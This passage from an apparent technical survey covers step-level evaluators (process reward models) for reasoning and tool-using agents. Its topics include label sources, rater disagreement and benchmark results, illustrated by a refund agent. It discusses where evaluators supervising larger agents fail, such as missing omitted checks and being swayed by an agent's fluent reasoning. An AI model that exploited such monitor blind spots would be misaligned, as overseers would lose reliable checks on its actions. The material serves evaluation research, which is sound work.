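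The timing of the evaluation also mattered. When Sohn and colleagues used the trained evaluator only to choose among finished answers, the best result was 77.6%. An earlier medical evaluator, *Med-PRM*, also checks steps against clinical guidelines, but only after the answer is complete, when it is too late to abandon a bad line of reasoning. Checking earlier requires a document search for every candidate step.

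### Where the labels come from

Training an evaluator requires many labelled reasoning steps. People can label them, but they are expensive and make mistakes. PRM800K took 800,000 human labels to cover about 12,000 mathematics problems. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) note that PRM800K's annotators qualified by agreeing with trusted labels more than 75% of the time. They infer that up to a quarter of the final labels might be wrong, which is a worst case rather than a measured error rate.

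The main alternative to marking steps by hand is to sample continuations from each step, a method also used to estimate the step's value. In 2023, Shao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the answers. They considered a soft label, which is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. This method produced about 440,000 labelled solutions without anyone marking a step, and they trained the evaluator on the hard labels. When the evaluator chose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems, 47.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote.

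Soft labels are as noisy as the estimates from the refund agent's eight restarts, with a standard error of about 0.18 when the true chance of success is 0.5. Hard labels have a bigger problem. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it one time in ten. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$, so the wrong step will probably get a good label. If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that the model solves it only one time in ten, the step gets a bad label 43% of the time. With 64 samples, both steps would nearly always get a good label. *SCAN* (2025) treats noise and the computation needed for sampling as the two main challenges for this method.

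A stronger model can label the steps instead, as the 235-billion-parameter model did for the medical evaluator. *SCAN* describes this as distilling the large model's ability to detect errors into a small one. The small model also learns to miss the errors that the large one misses, and it has no way to distinguish these mistakes from correct judgements.

For some problems a program can check each step exactly. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or ferrying cars, written in a formal language that specifies what every action requires and changes. Planning software then works out where each action leads, and the action gets one of five scores:

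| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current state | 0 |
| Possible, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| Forces the best remaining plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not part of any best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a best plan | 1 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, pushing a box into the wrong corner can score 0.25 because the player can't pull it out again. The researchers produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle. They report that adding these steps to PRM800K and the data from Shao and colleagues improved evaluators in mathematics and in other areas.

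The software determines each action's category exactly, but people chose the score for each category. An impossible action scores below a fatal one, and for many agents that order should be reversed. If the refund agent sends a malformed request, it gets an error message and can try again, whereas money sent to the wrong customer may be gone. The method also advances the puzzle by a best move each time before sampling the next set of actions. Every mistake therefore branches off a perfect run, and the evaluator isn't trained on what happens after a mistake.

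### What Qwen found when it compared the sources

Zhang and colleagues trained two more evaluators in addition to those trained on human labels and on their own continuations, and tested all four on ProcessBench. The table shows their F1 scores, with columns running from school problems on the left to olympiad problems on the right.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
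|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Shao and colleagues) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model with 72 billion parameters | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The evaluator trained on Qwen's continuations was the best on school problems and one of the worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 41.3% of the error-free solutions. One would expect this error from continuations, since a model often fails on a hard problem even from a sound starting point. The evaluator trained on the older set of continuations made the opposite error, passing 93.8% of the error-free solutions but finding the mistake in only 7.4% of the faulty ones. With labels from the judge model, the evaluator passed 97.1% of the error-free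 solutions and found 24.7% of the mistakes. With human labels, it found 35.7% of the mistakes, although people had labelled only problems from MATH, an easier collection.

When the evaluators had to choose the best of eight solutions, the judge model's labels led to 65.3% correct answers, slightly more than human labels and slightly fewer than Qwen's continuations.

The Qwen team also combined two of the cheaper sources of labels, the judge model and the continuations. It kept a solution only if both agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. An evaluator trained on this set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge model's labels, and much better than one trained on continuations alone. Hard labels performed about as well as soft labels before this filtering and substantially better after it.

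### Sixteen checks and a vote

Rahman and colleagues wanted labels without human annotators or known answers. They had a model check the same work many times:

1. A model with 14 billion parameters writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, for 64,000 solutions in total.
2. A second model, with 32 billion parameters, verifies each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. Each time, it comments on every step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution.
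3. For each step, a program takes the majority of the 16 marks.
4. The program picks at random one of the verifications whose marks match the majority on every step. The comments in the training example therefore fit its marks.
5. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the 14-billion-parameter model on the resulting examples, about 63,000 after filtering.

The trained evaluator scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. A version trained on one verification per solution scored 63.9, and one whose labeller was given the correct final answers scored 66.4. GPT-4o, a much more general model from OpenAI, scored 61.9 when prompted to do the same.

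Rahman and colleagues explain that labels made with the answers are worse because a labeller who knows the answer anchors on it. For example, the solution about masks claimed there are "2 days in a day" but still arrived at 12. A labeller told that the answer is 12 may therefore accept the bad step. If a solution ends in the wrong number, the labeller may mark sound steps before the mistake as wrong.

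This explanation is plausible, but the answers also helped, though less than voting did. With one verification per solution, the score was 63.9 without the answer, 2.5 points lower than with it. The published comparison doesn't include 16 votes combined with the answer, so it can't show whether the answer would still help once there is a vote.

To check the labels directly, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without looking at the model's marks. The majority agreed with them on 89% of steps and a single verification on 76%. If the verifier had a 24% chance of error on every step and its mistakes were independent, a majority of 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the verifier gets some steps wrong again and again, and more votes won't fix those. (Some of the disagreements may also be mistakes by the researchers.)

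The pipeline works without a larger model to label the data. When the 14-billion-parameter model verified the solutions itself, the trained evaluator still scored 65.1, compared with 52.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model when it was prompted without training.

### Checklists for web agents

Actions on a website may not be as easy to discard as mathematical solutions. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight. If an evaluator waits until the end to pick the best attempt, the customer may be left with eight non-refundable tickets. The paper's evaluator therefore scores possible actions before the agent takes one.

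It begins by turning the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each possible action, it writes some feedback and then judges every item on the list as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". With $L$ items, the score is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\big]$$

A checklist for the lamp might have four items: find the order, read the policy, get evidence of the damage, and issue the refund. After two steps, the first two items are done. Asking for a photograph next puts the third in progress and scores $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$. Paying immediately completes the fourth and scores $(1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75$. An evaluator that judged each item separately would therefore score paying without evidence higher. Rewriting the last item as "issue the refund after seeing evidence" would remove the problem.

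To train the evaluator, Kim and colleagues recorded people carrying out tasks on websites and had GPT-4o write the checklists. Other models proposed different actions at each step. A filter removed some that were different but not worse, and the rest served as examples of bad choices. The test used the same kind of data. At each step, the evaluator had to rank the human's action above four alternatives, and it passed a task only if it did so at every step. This standard is strict, since an evaluator that is right 80% of the time would pass a nine-step task only 13% of the time.

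The version with 8 billion parameters passed 85.0% of tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, while GPT-4o with a checklist passed 15.0%. All the published pass rates for WebArena are multiples of 5%, which suggests there were only about 20 tasks. But the gap was also large on a bigger collection of tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website, where the pass rates were 61.2% and 11.6%.

The evaluator also helped agents finish tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, completed 23.6% of 165 tasks by itself and 34.6% when the evaluator chose among five possible actions at each step. When GPT-4o-mini made that choice instead of the evaluator, it completed 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one.

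Kim and colleagues estimate that their evaluator costs about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. They based this on the hourly price of a graphics processor and the number of cases it could handle, so the saving depends on keeping the processor busy. A shop with ten refunds a day might spend less by paying for each call to a large model.

### Is checking easier than producing?

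Developers who use a small evaluator to supervise a larger agent rely on an argument with four premises:

- Checking a step takes less ability than producing it.
- A small model has that ability or can acquire it through training.
- The evaluator has the facts it needs for the check.
- The larger agent's steps are similar enough to those the evaluator trained on.

If all four hold, a small evaluator should be able to judge a larger agent.

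Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes many attempts, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes a single multiplication. Many steps in agent tasks lack this advantage. If the refund agent reports that no courier's report exists, an evaluator can confirm this only by repeating the search. Exploratory actions can even be harder to judge than to take. An agent can scroll down a page without knowing what is there, but an evaluator scoring that step has to guess. One of the most common mistakes Kim and colleagues found was a low score for scrolling when the next screen contained the information the agent needed.

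The ability to solve problems does not guarantee the ability to check them either. Rahman and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that solves 83.6% of a set of competition problems. When prompted to find mistakes in solutions to problems from the same collection, it scored an F1 of only 25.7. The two figures measure different things, and the model may have struggled with the grading instructions, but 25.7 is still a very poor result for a good solver. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same model on human labels scored much higher, at 62.6.

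Missing facts are harder to fix by training. Suppose the refund agent writes, "This lamp is under recall, so the customer doesn't need to send a photograph." The reasoning is fine if the recall exists. An evaluator without the recall list can judge only whether the claim is plausible, and a larger agent is likely to have learned more true facts that a smaller model would rate as implausible. Looking up evidence helps if the list is in the documents and the search finds it. Even then, some of a small evaluator's knowledge may come from a much larger model, as with the medical evaluator, whose teacher had 235 billion parameters.

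There is good evidence that trained evaluators can improve agents larger than themselves. Xia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter evaluator on runs by an agent of the same size, and it improved a 70-billion-parameter agent by 12.6 points. The medical evaluator, half the size of the model it guided, raised that model's accuracy from 67.0% to 82.3%, while a majority vote reached 75.1%. The web evaluator raised GPT-4o's success rate from 31.5% to 39.4%, but GPT-4o-mini, used in the same role without evaluator training, lowered it to 26.7%.

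All of these evaluators chose among several candidates, which is easier than deciding whether one step is sound. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and makes two independent attempts. Both succeed 36% of the time, and exactly one succeeds 48% of the time. An evaluator that picks the successful attempt in 70% of those mixed cases raises the success rate to $0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.7$, or about 70%. If the shop used an equally unreliable evaluator to approve or block individual payments, it would get about three in ten wrong.

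## Human raters: how people score steps, and where they disagree

Researchers train many step evaluators on human labels and test most of the others against such labels. Disagreement among people about which steps are wrong limits both uses, and how much people disagree depends heavily on what they have to decide.

### How OpenAI's raters labelled 800,000 steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected the PRM800K dataset. Raters read a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one approach.

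The neutral label has two definitions. In the main text of the paper, a neutral step is an ambiguous one, such as a step that is subtly misleading or one that is valid but a poor idea. In the appendix, it is correct, reasonable and easy to check, but makes no progress. OpenAI's written instructions to the raters are closer to the appendix definition, and they leave room for judgement. To find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, a solver might work out 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on until a pattern appears. Under the instructions, the first few powers count as progress and later ones as stalling. A rater may reasonably switch labels anywhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, so two careful raters could disagree on several steps. Raters also had to mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it, so a negative label doesn't always mean that the step is wrong.

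In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, raters judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own step if all were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long strings of neutral steps. In the second phase, raters read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

For the second phase, the researchers had their current evaluator score many solutions to each problem, then sent raters the convincing but wrong ones, which had high scores and incorrect final answers. The evaluator had missed at least one mistake in nearly all of these, so labeling them was likely to help improve it. The researchers retrained it on the new labels and repeated the process for ten rounds. To estimate the benefit of this selection, they ran an experiment in which their large evaluator replaced the human raters. Labels from a selection of mostly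 convincing wrong solutions were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels from a random selection.

The researchers gave raters 30 test questions to check that they met the 75% agreement required for the second phase. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test questions into the ordinary work in each round. They removed raters whose quality fell too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues compared an evaluator trained on these labels with one trained only on final answers. For each of 500 problems, both evaluators chose from up to 1,860 solutions. The step-trained evaluator chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the answer-trained one 72.4%, while a majority vote reached 69.6%. However, the answer-trained evaluator had about ten times as much training data, and PRM800K consisted mostly of wrong solutions. In a fairer experiment, they trained smaller evaluators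 on identical solutions, using labels from the large evaluator. The ones trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

These results date from 2023. The Qwen team later compared human step labels with labels from restarts and found that the human labels were no better for choosing solutions.

### First error or every step

PRM800K leaves the steps after the first error unlabelled, while Uesato and colleagues counted them all as incorrect. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for the labelling tool Potato, describes a mode that does the latter automatically. An evaluator trained on data with these steps marked incorrect learns to score every step after a mistake as incorrect, including one that corrects the mistake.

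Raters who stop at the first error don't have to judge later steps that follow logically from a mistake, as the refund agent's payment did. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the error-finding test, gives the example of correct algebra that uses $x=2$ when the right value is 3.

Stopping at the first mistake also saves time. In one record from the published PRM800K data, a solution has more than a dozen steps and a mistake in the third. The rater spent 4 minutes and 38 seconds on it, including the time to rate four alternatives to the faulty step, and didn't have to label the remaining steps.

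Labelling only the first error loses information. A five-step run has six possible first-error labels (one for each step and one for "no error"), so the label carries at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. Giving every step one of three labels allows $3^5 = 243$ combinations, which carry at most 7.9 bits. Some of the lost information is useful. The raters for *AgentProcessBench* labelled every step, and in the failed runs from one of its four sources, a collection of tool-calling tasks, they marked 64.3% of the steps as correct and effective.

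With agents, even the time saving can disappear. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked raters for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, so a rater who finds a mistake at step 30 has to keep reading to see whether the agent fixes it. The runs averaged 156 steps, and the median run continued for 48 steps after the decisive error.

### Raw agreement and kappa

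Raw agreement is the share of steps that two raters label the same way. It can be high even when they agree on hardly any of the mistakes. Suppose two raters check 100 steps from refund runs:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 88 | 5 |
| Rater A: wrong | 5 | 2 |

Raters A and B agree on 90 of 100 steps, but on only 2 of the 12 steps that at least one of them called wrong. A rater who approved every step without reading it would agree with A on 93 steps, more than B does.

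Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Both raters call 93% of steps correct and 7% wrong, so $p_e = 0.93^2 + 0.07^2 = 0.87$ and $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.87)/(1 - 0.87) = 0.23$. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the rater who approves everything gets 0. If each rater had called half the steps wrong, the same raw agreement of 90% would give a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make similar corrections for more than two raters.

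Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it can be low even when accuracy is high, as *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, points out. Comparing kappas from studies with very different shares of wrong steps is therefore risky. A table of counts like the one above avoids this problem.

### How often raters agree

In mathematics, Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to find the first error in each solution, adding a fourth and fifth if necessary until three chose the same step or agreed that there was no error. When a solution had an error, the first three experts agreed on 66.7% of solutions to school problems but only 47.8% of solutions in the hardest collection. When a solution had no errors, they agreed between 80.1% and 95.9% of the time. These percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed.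 If those are counted as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all solutions.

Raters of agent runs have sometimes done better. For *AgentProcessBench*, two experts labelled each of 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.767. This implies chance agreement of about 53%, so the raw agreement is much more informative here than in the refund example. However, the raters could see labels from three language models. The researchers argue that the raters still judged independently, because their final labels matched each model's only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the models' labels may still have pushed both raters the same way on doubtful steps.

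*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 among three raters who labeled 2,264 actions by agents that operate computers. The raters decided whether each action fitted the task and, if not, which of three kinds of misalignment it showed. Another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen.

Agreement was much lower when raters had to find the one step that caused a failure. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of master's and doctoral students in computer science chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. A developer deciding which part of an agent to fix would often have looked at a different part of the run depending on which rater they relied on.

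The quality of a whole run is also difficult to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), contractors rated 106 runs by a web agent. Agreement (kappa) was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, and 0.36 to 0.45 on whether it had worked well, regardless of the result.

Raters also find it easier to notice a fault than to classify it. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two AI researchers labelled 185 runs. They agreed on whether any failure label applied in 87.6% of runs, but chose identical sets of labels in only 63.2%. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with experience in agent safety labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the final labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from, but only 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed. Counts of each error type are therefore likely to be less reliable than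 counts of all errors.

### Criteria drift

Measures of agreement compare raters with each other, but a rater can also disagree with their own earlier labels. One cause is that people change their standards as they see more outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift". They watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's output. The user grades some examples as good or bad, and EvalGen then selects automatic checks that fit the grades. In the study, the outputs were lists of names and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets.

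The developers' criteria drifted as they added new ones when they saw a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted the ones they had. Two developers at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept lists in which most items were. One of the two twice graded an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way makes a rater look more reliable, but the labels no longer reflect what the rater thinks.

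Criteria might settle with more practice, though Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a changed system produces different outputs. Nine people grading short lists is weak evidence about agent trajectories, but the same problem is easy to imagine there. Someone rating refund runs might at first approve any run in which the agent read the policy. Fifty runs later, the rater notices an agent paying without proof of damage and starts marking this as wrong. Earlier runs with the same mistake are still labeled correct, so an evaluator trained on all the labels gets contradictory examples. If the shop uses the labels to track its agent over time, the agent will appear to have got worse.

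### Rubrics, relabelling and adjudication

A written rubric reduces disagreement about what the labels mean, but raters can still apply it differently. After practice on 100 runs, *LongRCA Bench* kept its definition of a root cause and its decision rules fixed throughout the main labelling, yet its raters still disagreed on the root-cause step more than half the time.

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria may make raters more consistent. *iOSWorld* compared four human raters with a judge model. The raters' kappas with the judge ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 for whole tasks and from 0.67 to 0.72 for individual criteria. The researchers take the narrower range as a sign of greater consistency, but part of the difference is probably due to sample size. Each rater graded only 26 to 47 runs, and a run can have several criteria, so the kappas for criteria would vary less anyway.

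To address criteria drift, Shankar and colleagues suggest asking people to regrade outputs after the criteria change, as teachers do after updating a rubric. Storing the rubric version with each label shows which labels need review. Hidden test questions like OpenAI's can reveal when a rater drifts from the researchers' standard, but not when that standard is out of date.

Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain. For *LongRCA Bench*, two experts reviewed conflicting labels against the original runs, and the final checks removed 60 of 1,200 runs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which also traces failures to a single step, three raters discussed uncertain cases until all of them agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence that three new raters would reach the same answer, and two of the original raters may have given in to a confident third.

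*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, keeps each rater's original label separate from the final one. It also dropped four samples because more than one label was defensible. That is reasonable for a test that needs a single right answer, but agents in use will keep producing such steps. A developer could keep them in training data and record the split, for example by labeling a step 0.67 instead of 1 when two of three raters call it correct.

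Adjudicated labels are good enough to compare evaluators, but they still depend on the rubric and the group of raters. When a decent evaluator contradicts a label, someone should reread the step before counting it as the evaluator's mistake.

### Long runs, hard problems and persuasive text

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts spent 84 hours in total finding the decisive errors in 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. To check whether an agent had missed something on a website, they had to visit the site themselves. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

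People probably make more mistakes after hours of this work, but these figures can't show it, because difficult runs also produce unsure labels. Giving raters some of the same runs early and late in a session would help separate fatigue from difficulty. The *LongRCA Bench* raters used summaries written by a language model to navigate, but had to base their labels on the original record. Summaries reduce the reading, but a rater may never look at a step that the summary leaves out.

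Even expert raters can struggle with hard problems. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The researchers gave them reference solutions, which OpenAI had deliberately withheld from its raters. A reference solution helps a rater who is lost, but it may also make an unusual but valid approach look wrong. Checking only final answers would miss many faulty steps. In the hardest set of problems, the experts found a faulty step in 51.8% of the solutions that ended in the right answer, compared with 3.5% for school problems.

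Fluent explanations can sway raters as well. Rosset and colleagues' contractors first judged the web agent's runs on their own, then saw an automatic evaluator's verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their judgements about whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to the evaluator finding failures that the raters had missed. This is plausible, since people easily overlook a detail in one of many screenshots, but raters might also have accepted well-written criticisms that were wrong. Showing raters some deliberately false criticisms would help distinguish between these explanations.

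The same doubt applies when people check a judge model's verdicts instead of labelling runs from scratch. Raters who did this for *Counsel* (2026), a collection of such checks, agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.78), but they could have agreed because the judge's explanations persuaded all of them.

The agent's chain of thought can also sway raters. A rater may accept the refund agent's third step because the agent explains so reasonably why the customer's word is enough. One precaution is to show raters the actions and their results first, and the reasoning only after they have made an initial judgement. Raters would then see that the refund agent never asked for a photograph before they read its explanation.

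## How accurately evaluators find faulty steps

An evaluator can miss a faulty step or flag a sound one. It can avoid the first mistake by rejecting every step, or the second by approving every step. A useful test therefore needs both faulty and fault-free work, and a scoring method that gives either strategy a low score.

### The first mistake in a mathematical solution

ProcessBench, the error-finding test from Zheng and colleagues, has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems range from school exercises to olympiad questions. Some models put a blank line after almost every sentence and others wrote in long blocks, so the researchers had a larger model split the solutions again so that each step was one complete piece of reasoning. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers before the experts labelled them.

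The evaluator reads a problem and the numbered steps of a solution, then identifies the first wrong step or answers −1 if there is none. It gets no credit for choosing an adjacent step. A step can be wrong because of a bad calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification.

If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the evaluator names the right step, and $b$ is the share of fault-free solutions that it passes, the score is their harmonic mean:

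$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on fault-free ones, and it stays close to the lower of the two. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model built for programming, found the first error in 2.1% of the faulty solutions to one set of olympiad problems and passed 99.1% of the fault-free ones. The ordinary average of these figures is about 51%, but the F1 is 4.1%.

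Plain accuracy would overstate the coding model's ability even more if most solutions were sound, as they should be with a good agent. If nine in ten solutions were fault-free, the coding model would be right 89% of the time. GPT-4o would be right only 57% of the time, because it passed just 58.4% of the sound solutions on the same problems, though it found 45.8% of the errors. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the coding model, even though it almost never finds an error.

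F1 weights missed errors and false alarms equally, so models with the same score can make very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B both scored 46.7 on these problems. Llama-3.1 found 35.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 30.1% of the sound solutions, while Llama-3.3 found 31.0% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. A shop that holds every flagged refund for review would much prefer Llama-3.3.

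The original results are from 2024:

| Evaluator | School problems | Hardest problems | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Classifier with 7 billion parameters, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, the best of the other trained evaluators | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

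These models are all old now, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Training improved quickly, and the 14-billion-parameter evaluator that Rahman and colleagues trained a year later reached 67.5. But the drop in scores from left to right in the table still matters, because an evaluator that does well on easy work may be nearly useless on hard work, where an agent makes most of its mistakes.

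The Skywork evaluator gives each step a number, so the researchers had to pick a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. They used the threshold that worked best on school problems. Choosing the best threshold for the olympiad set in hindsight instead raised the evaluator's F1 there only from 22.9 to 27.1.

QwQ's score also depended on how the model was run. It averaged 49.1 when it answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, and 71.5 when the result was decided by a vote across eight sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that does not reason at length before answering, voting changed the score by less than three points.

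### Which kinds of mistake get through

A score for finding errors doesn't show which errors the evaluator misses. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw. They also included correct solutions that reach the same answer in different ways. The test has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels, and its main score is a normalised measure of how well an evaluator identifies the wrong steps.

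| What the evaluator has to handle | People | Qwen's trained evaluator (72 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-R1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.4 | 63.0 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Claims that contradict known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 | 68.5 |
| A rule used where it doesn't apply | 81.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
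| False claims made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 75.4 |
| Missing conditions or premises | 81.6 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| Subtle alterations that look correct | 82.1 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Several correct routes to one answer | 96.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Overall, people scored 83.8 and the best model, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2, scored 68.8. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on a sample of 394 cases to save money. These results are from early 2025 or before.

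The trained evaluator is better at noticing false statements than missing ones. It is therefore less likely to catch the refund agent's fault, because the agent left out a check and every line it did write could be true.

The low score for redundant steps is harder to interpret because those steps are correct. An evaluator trained to judge correctness should not mark them down, so a developer who wants shorter runs will need a different evaluator. The near-perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence that an evaluator can find faulty steps, because those solutions contain no errors. Even MetaMath-13B, which scored only 49.4 overall, got 99.5 in that row.

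GPT-4o wrote the flaws, which may be easier or harder to spot than mistakes models make by accident. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, so a few percent of the labels are probably wrong.

### Tests with tool-using agents

*ToolPRMBench*, from January 2026, gives the evaluator a simpler task. Each of its 984 cases contains the history of a run, descriptions of the available tools, and two possible next actions, one correct and one wrong but plausible. The evaluator has to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

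The researchers produced the wrong actions in two ways. In the first, a model saw a correct run up to some point and proposed the next action. If the proposed action differed from the correct one in the tool or the important arguments, the two actions became a case. This produces isolated mistakes that follow only correct steps. In the second, an agent attempted the whole task. When it failed, a language model found the first wrong step and wrote a correction, which gives a history more like that of a real failure.

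An action that differs from the reference may still be fine, so GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every pair. The researchers kept the pairs that all three models approved and had people review some of the pairs the models disagreed on. In a random sample of 100 checked cases, people agreed with the models' verdict on 96.

They then trained three small evaluators from the same 4-billion-parameter model. One learned to output only its choice. Another learned to write an explanation like GPT-5 mini's before choosing. The third was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

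Many of the untrained open models, and many of the evaluators built for mathematics or websites, scored below 55%. The small evaluator trained by reinforcement learning did much better than any of them. It is less clear whether it also beat the large commercial models, because *ToolPRMBench* ranks those models first overall but also describes the small evaluator as outperforming them. The small evaluator is at least competitive with the commercial models and is much smaller.

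GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested on cases they had helped select, which probably raised their scores, because cases where they disagreed with the label were more likely to be removed. The small evaluators may also have had an advantage, because they had trained on cases from two of the four sources of tasks. On unfamiliar sources, the evaluator that only chose got 20.4% worse in relative terms and the one that imitated explanations got 13.6% worse, while the one trained by reinforcement learning still improved. The results on unfamiliar sources matter most for a shop with its own tools and policies, because its tasks would also be unfamiliar to the evaluator.

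*AgentProcessBench*, from March 2026, is harder because the evaluator must label every step of a run as correct, neutral or wrong, with nothing to compare it against. The 20 language models tested showed a strong tendency to label steps as correct, and they often could not tell harmless exploration from a mistake.

An evaluator that labelled every step "correct" would match about 63% of the human labels, based on the published share of correct steps in each group of runs. The three models whose labels the annotators could consult (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did only slightly better, at 66.9% to 72.1%, well below the 89.1% agreement between the human experts.

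The benchmark also reports whether an evaluator finds the first error in a run, partly because the share of correct steps can be misleading. A 4-billion-parameter model finished the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on difficult tasks, before one mistake could lead to several more.

### Recall and paired discrimination

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judge models on a problem very similar to the lamp problem. At a simulated support desk, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm the order is eligible, refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. The refund tool pays whether or not the agent has confirmed eligibility, as a real payment system would.

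A script carried out the procedure correctly in 100 runs. A program then created 300 faulty runs by making one change to a correct run and replaying it, so the tools' responses are genuine. Nobody had to label the faults because each one and its location were already known.

Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the case still ends in the right refund or escalation, and loud if it doesn't. Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, judged all 400 runs twice. Once it read only the request and the final reply. The other time it read the whole trajectory, with instructions to check each step. The table gives its recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged:

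| Fault (50 runs each) | Silent or loud | Reply changed? | Reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Silent | No | 34% | 100% |
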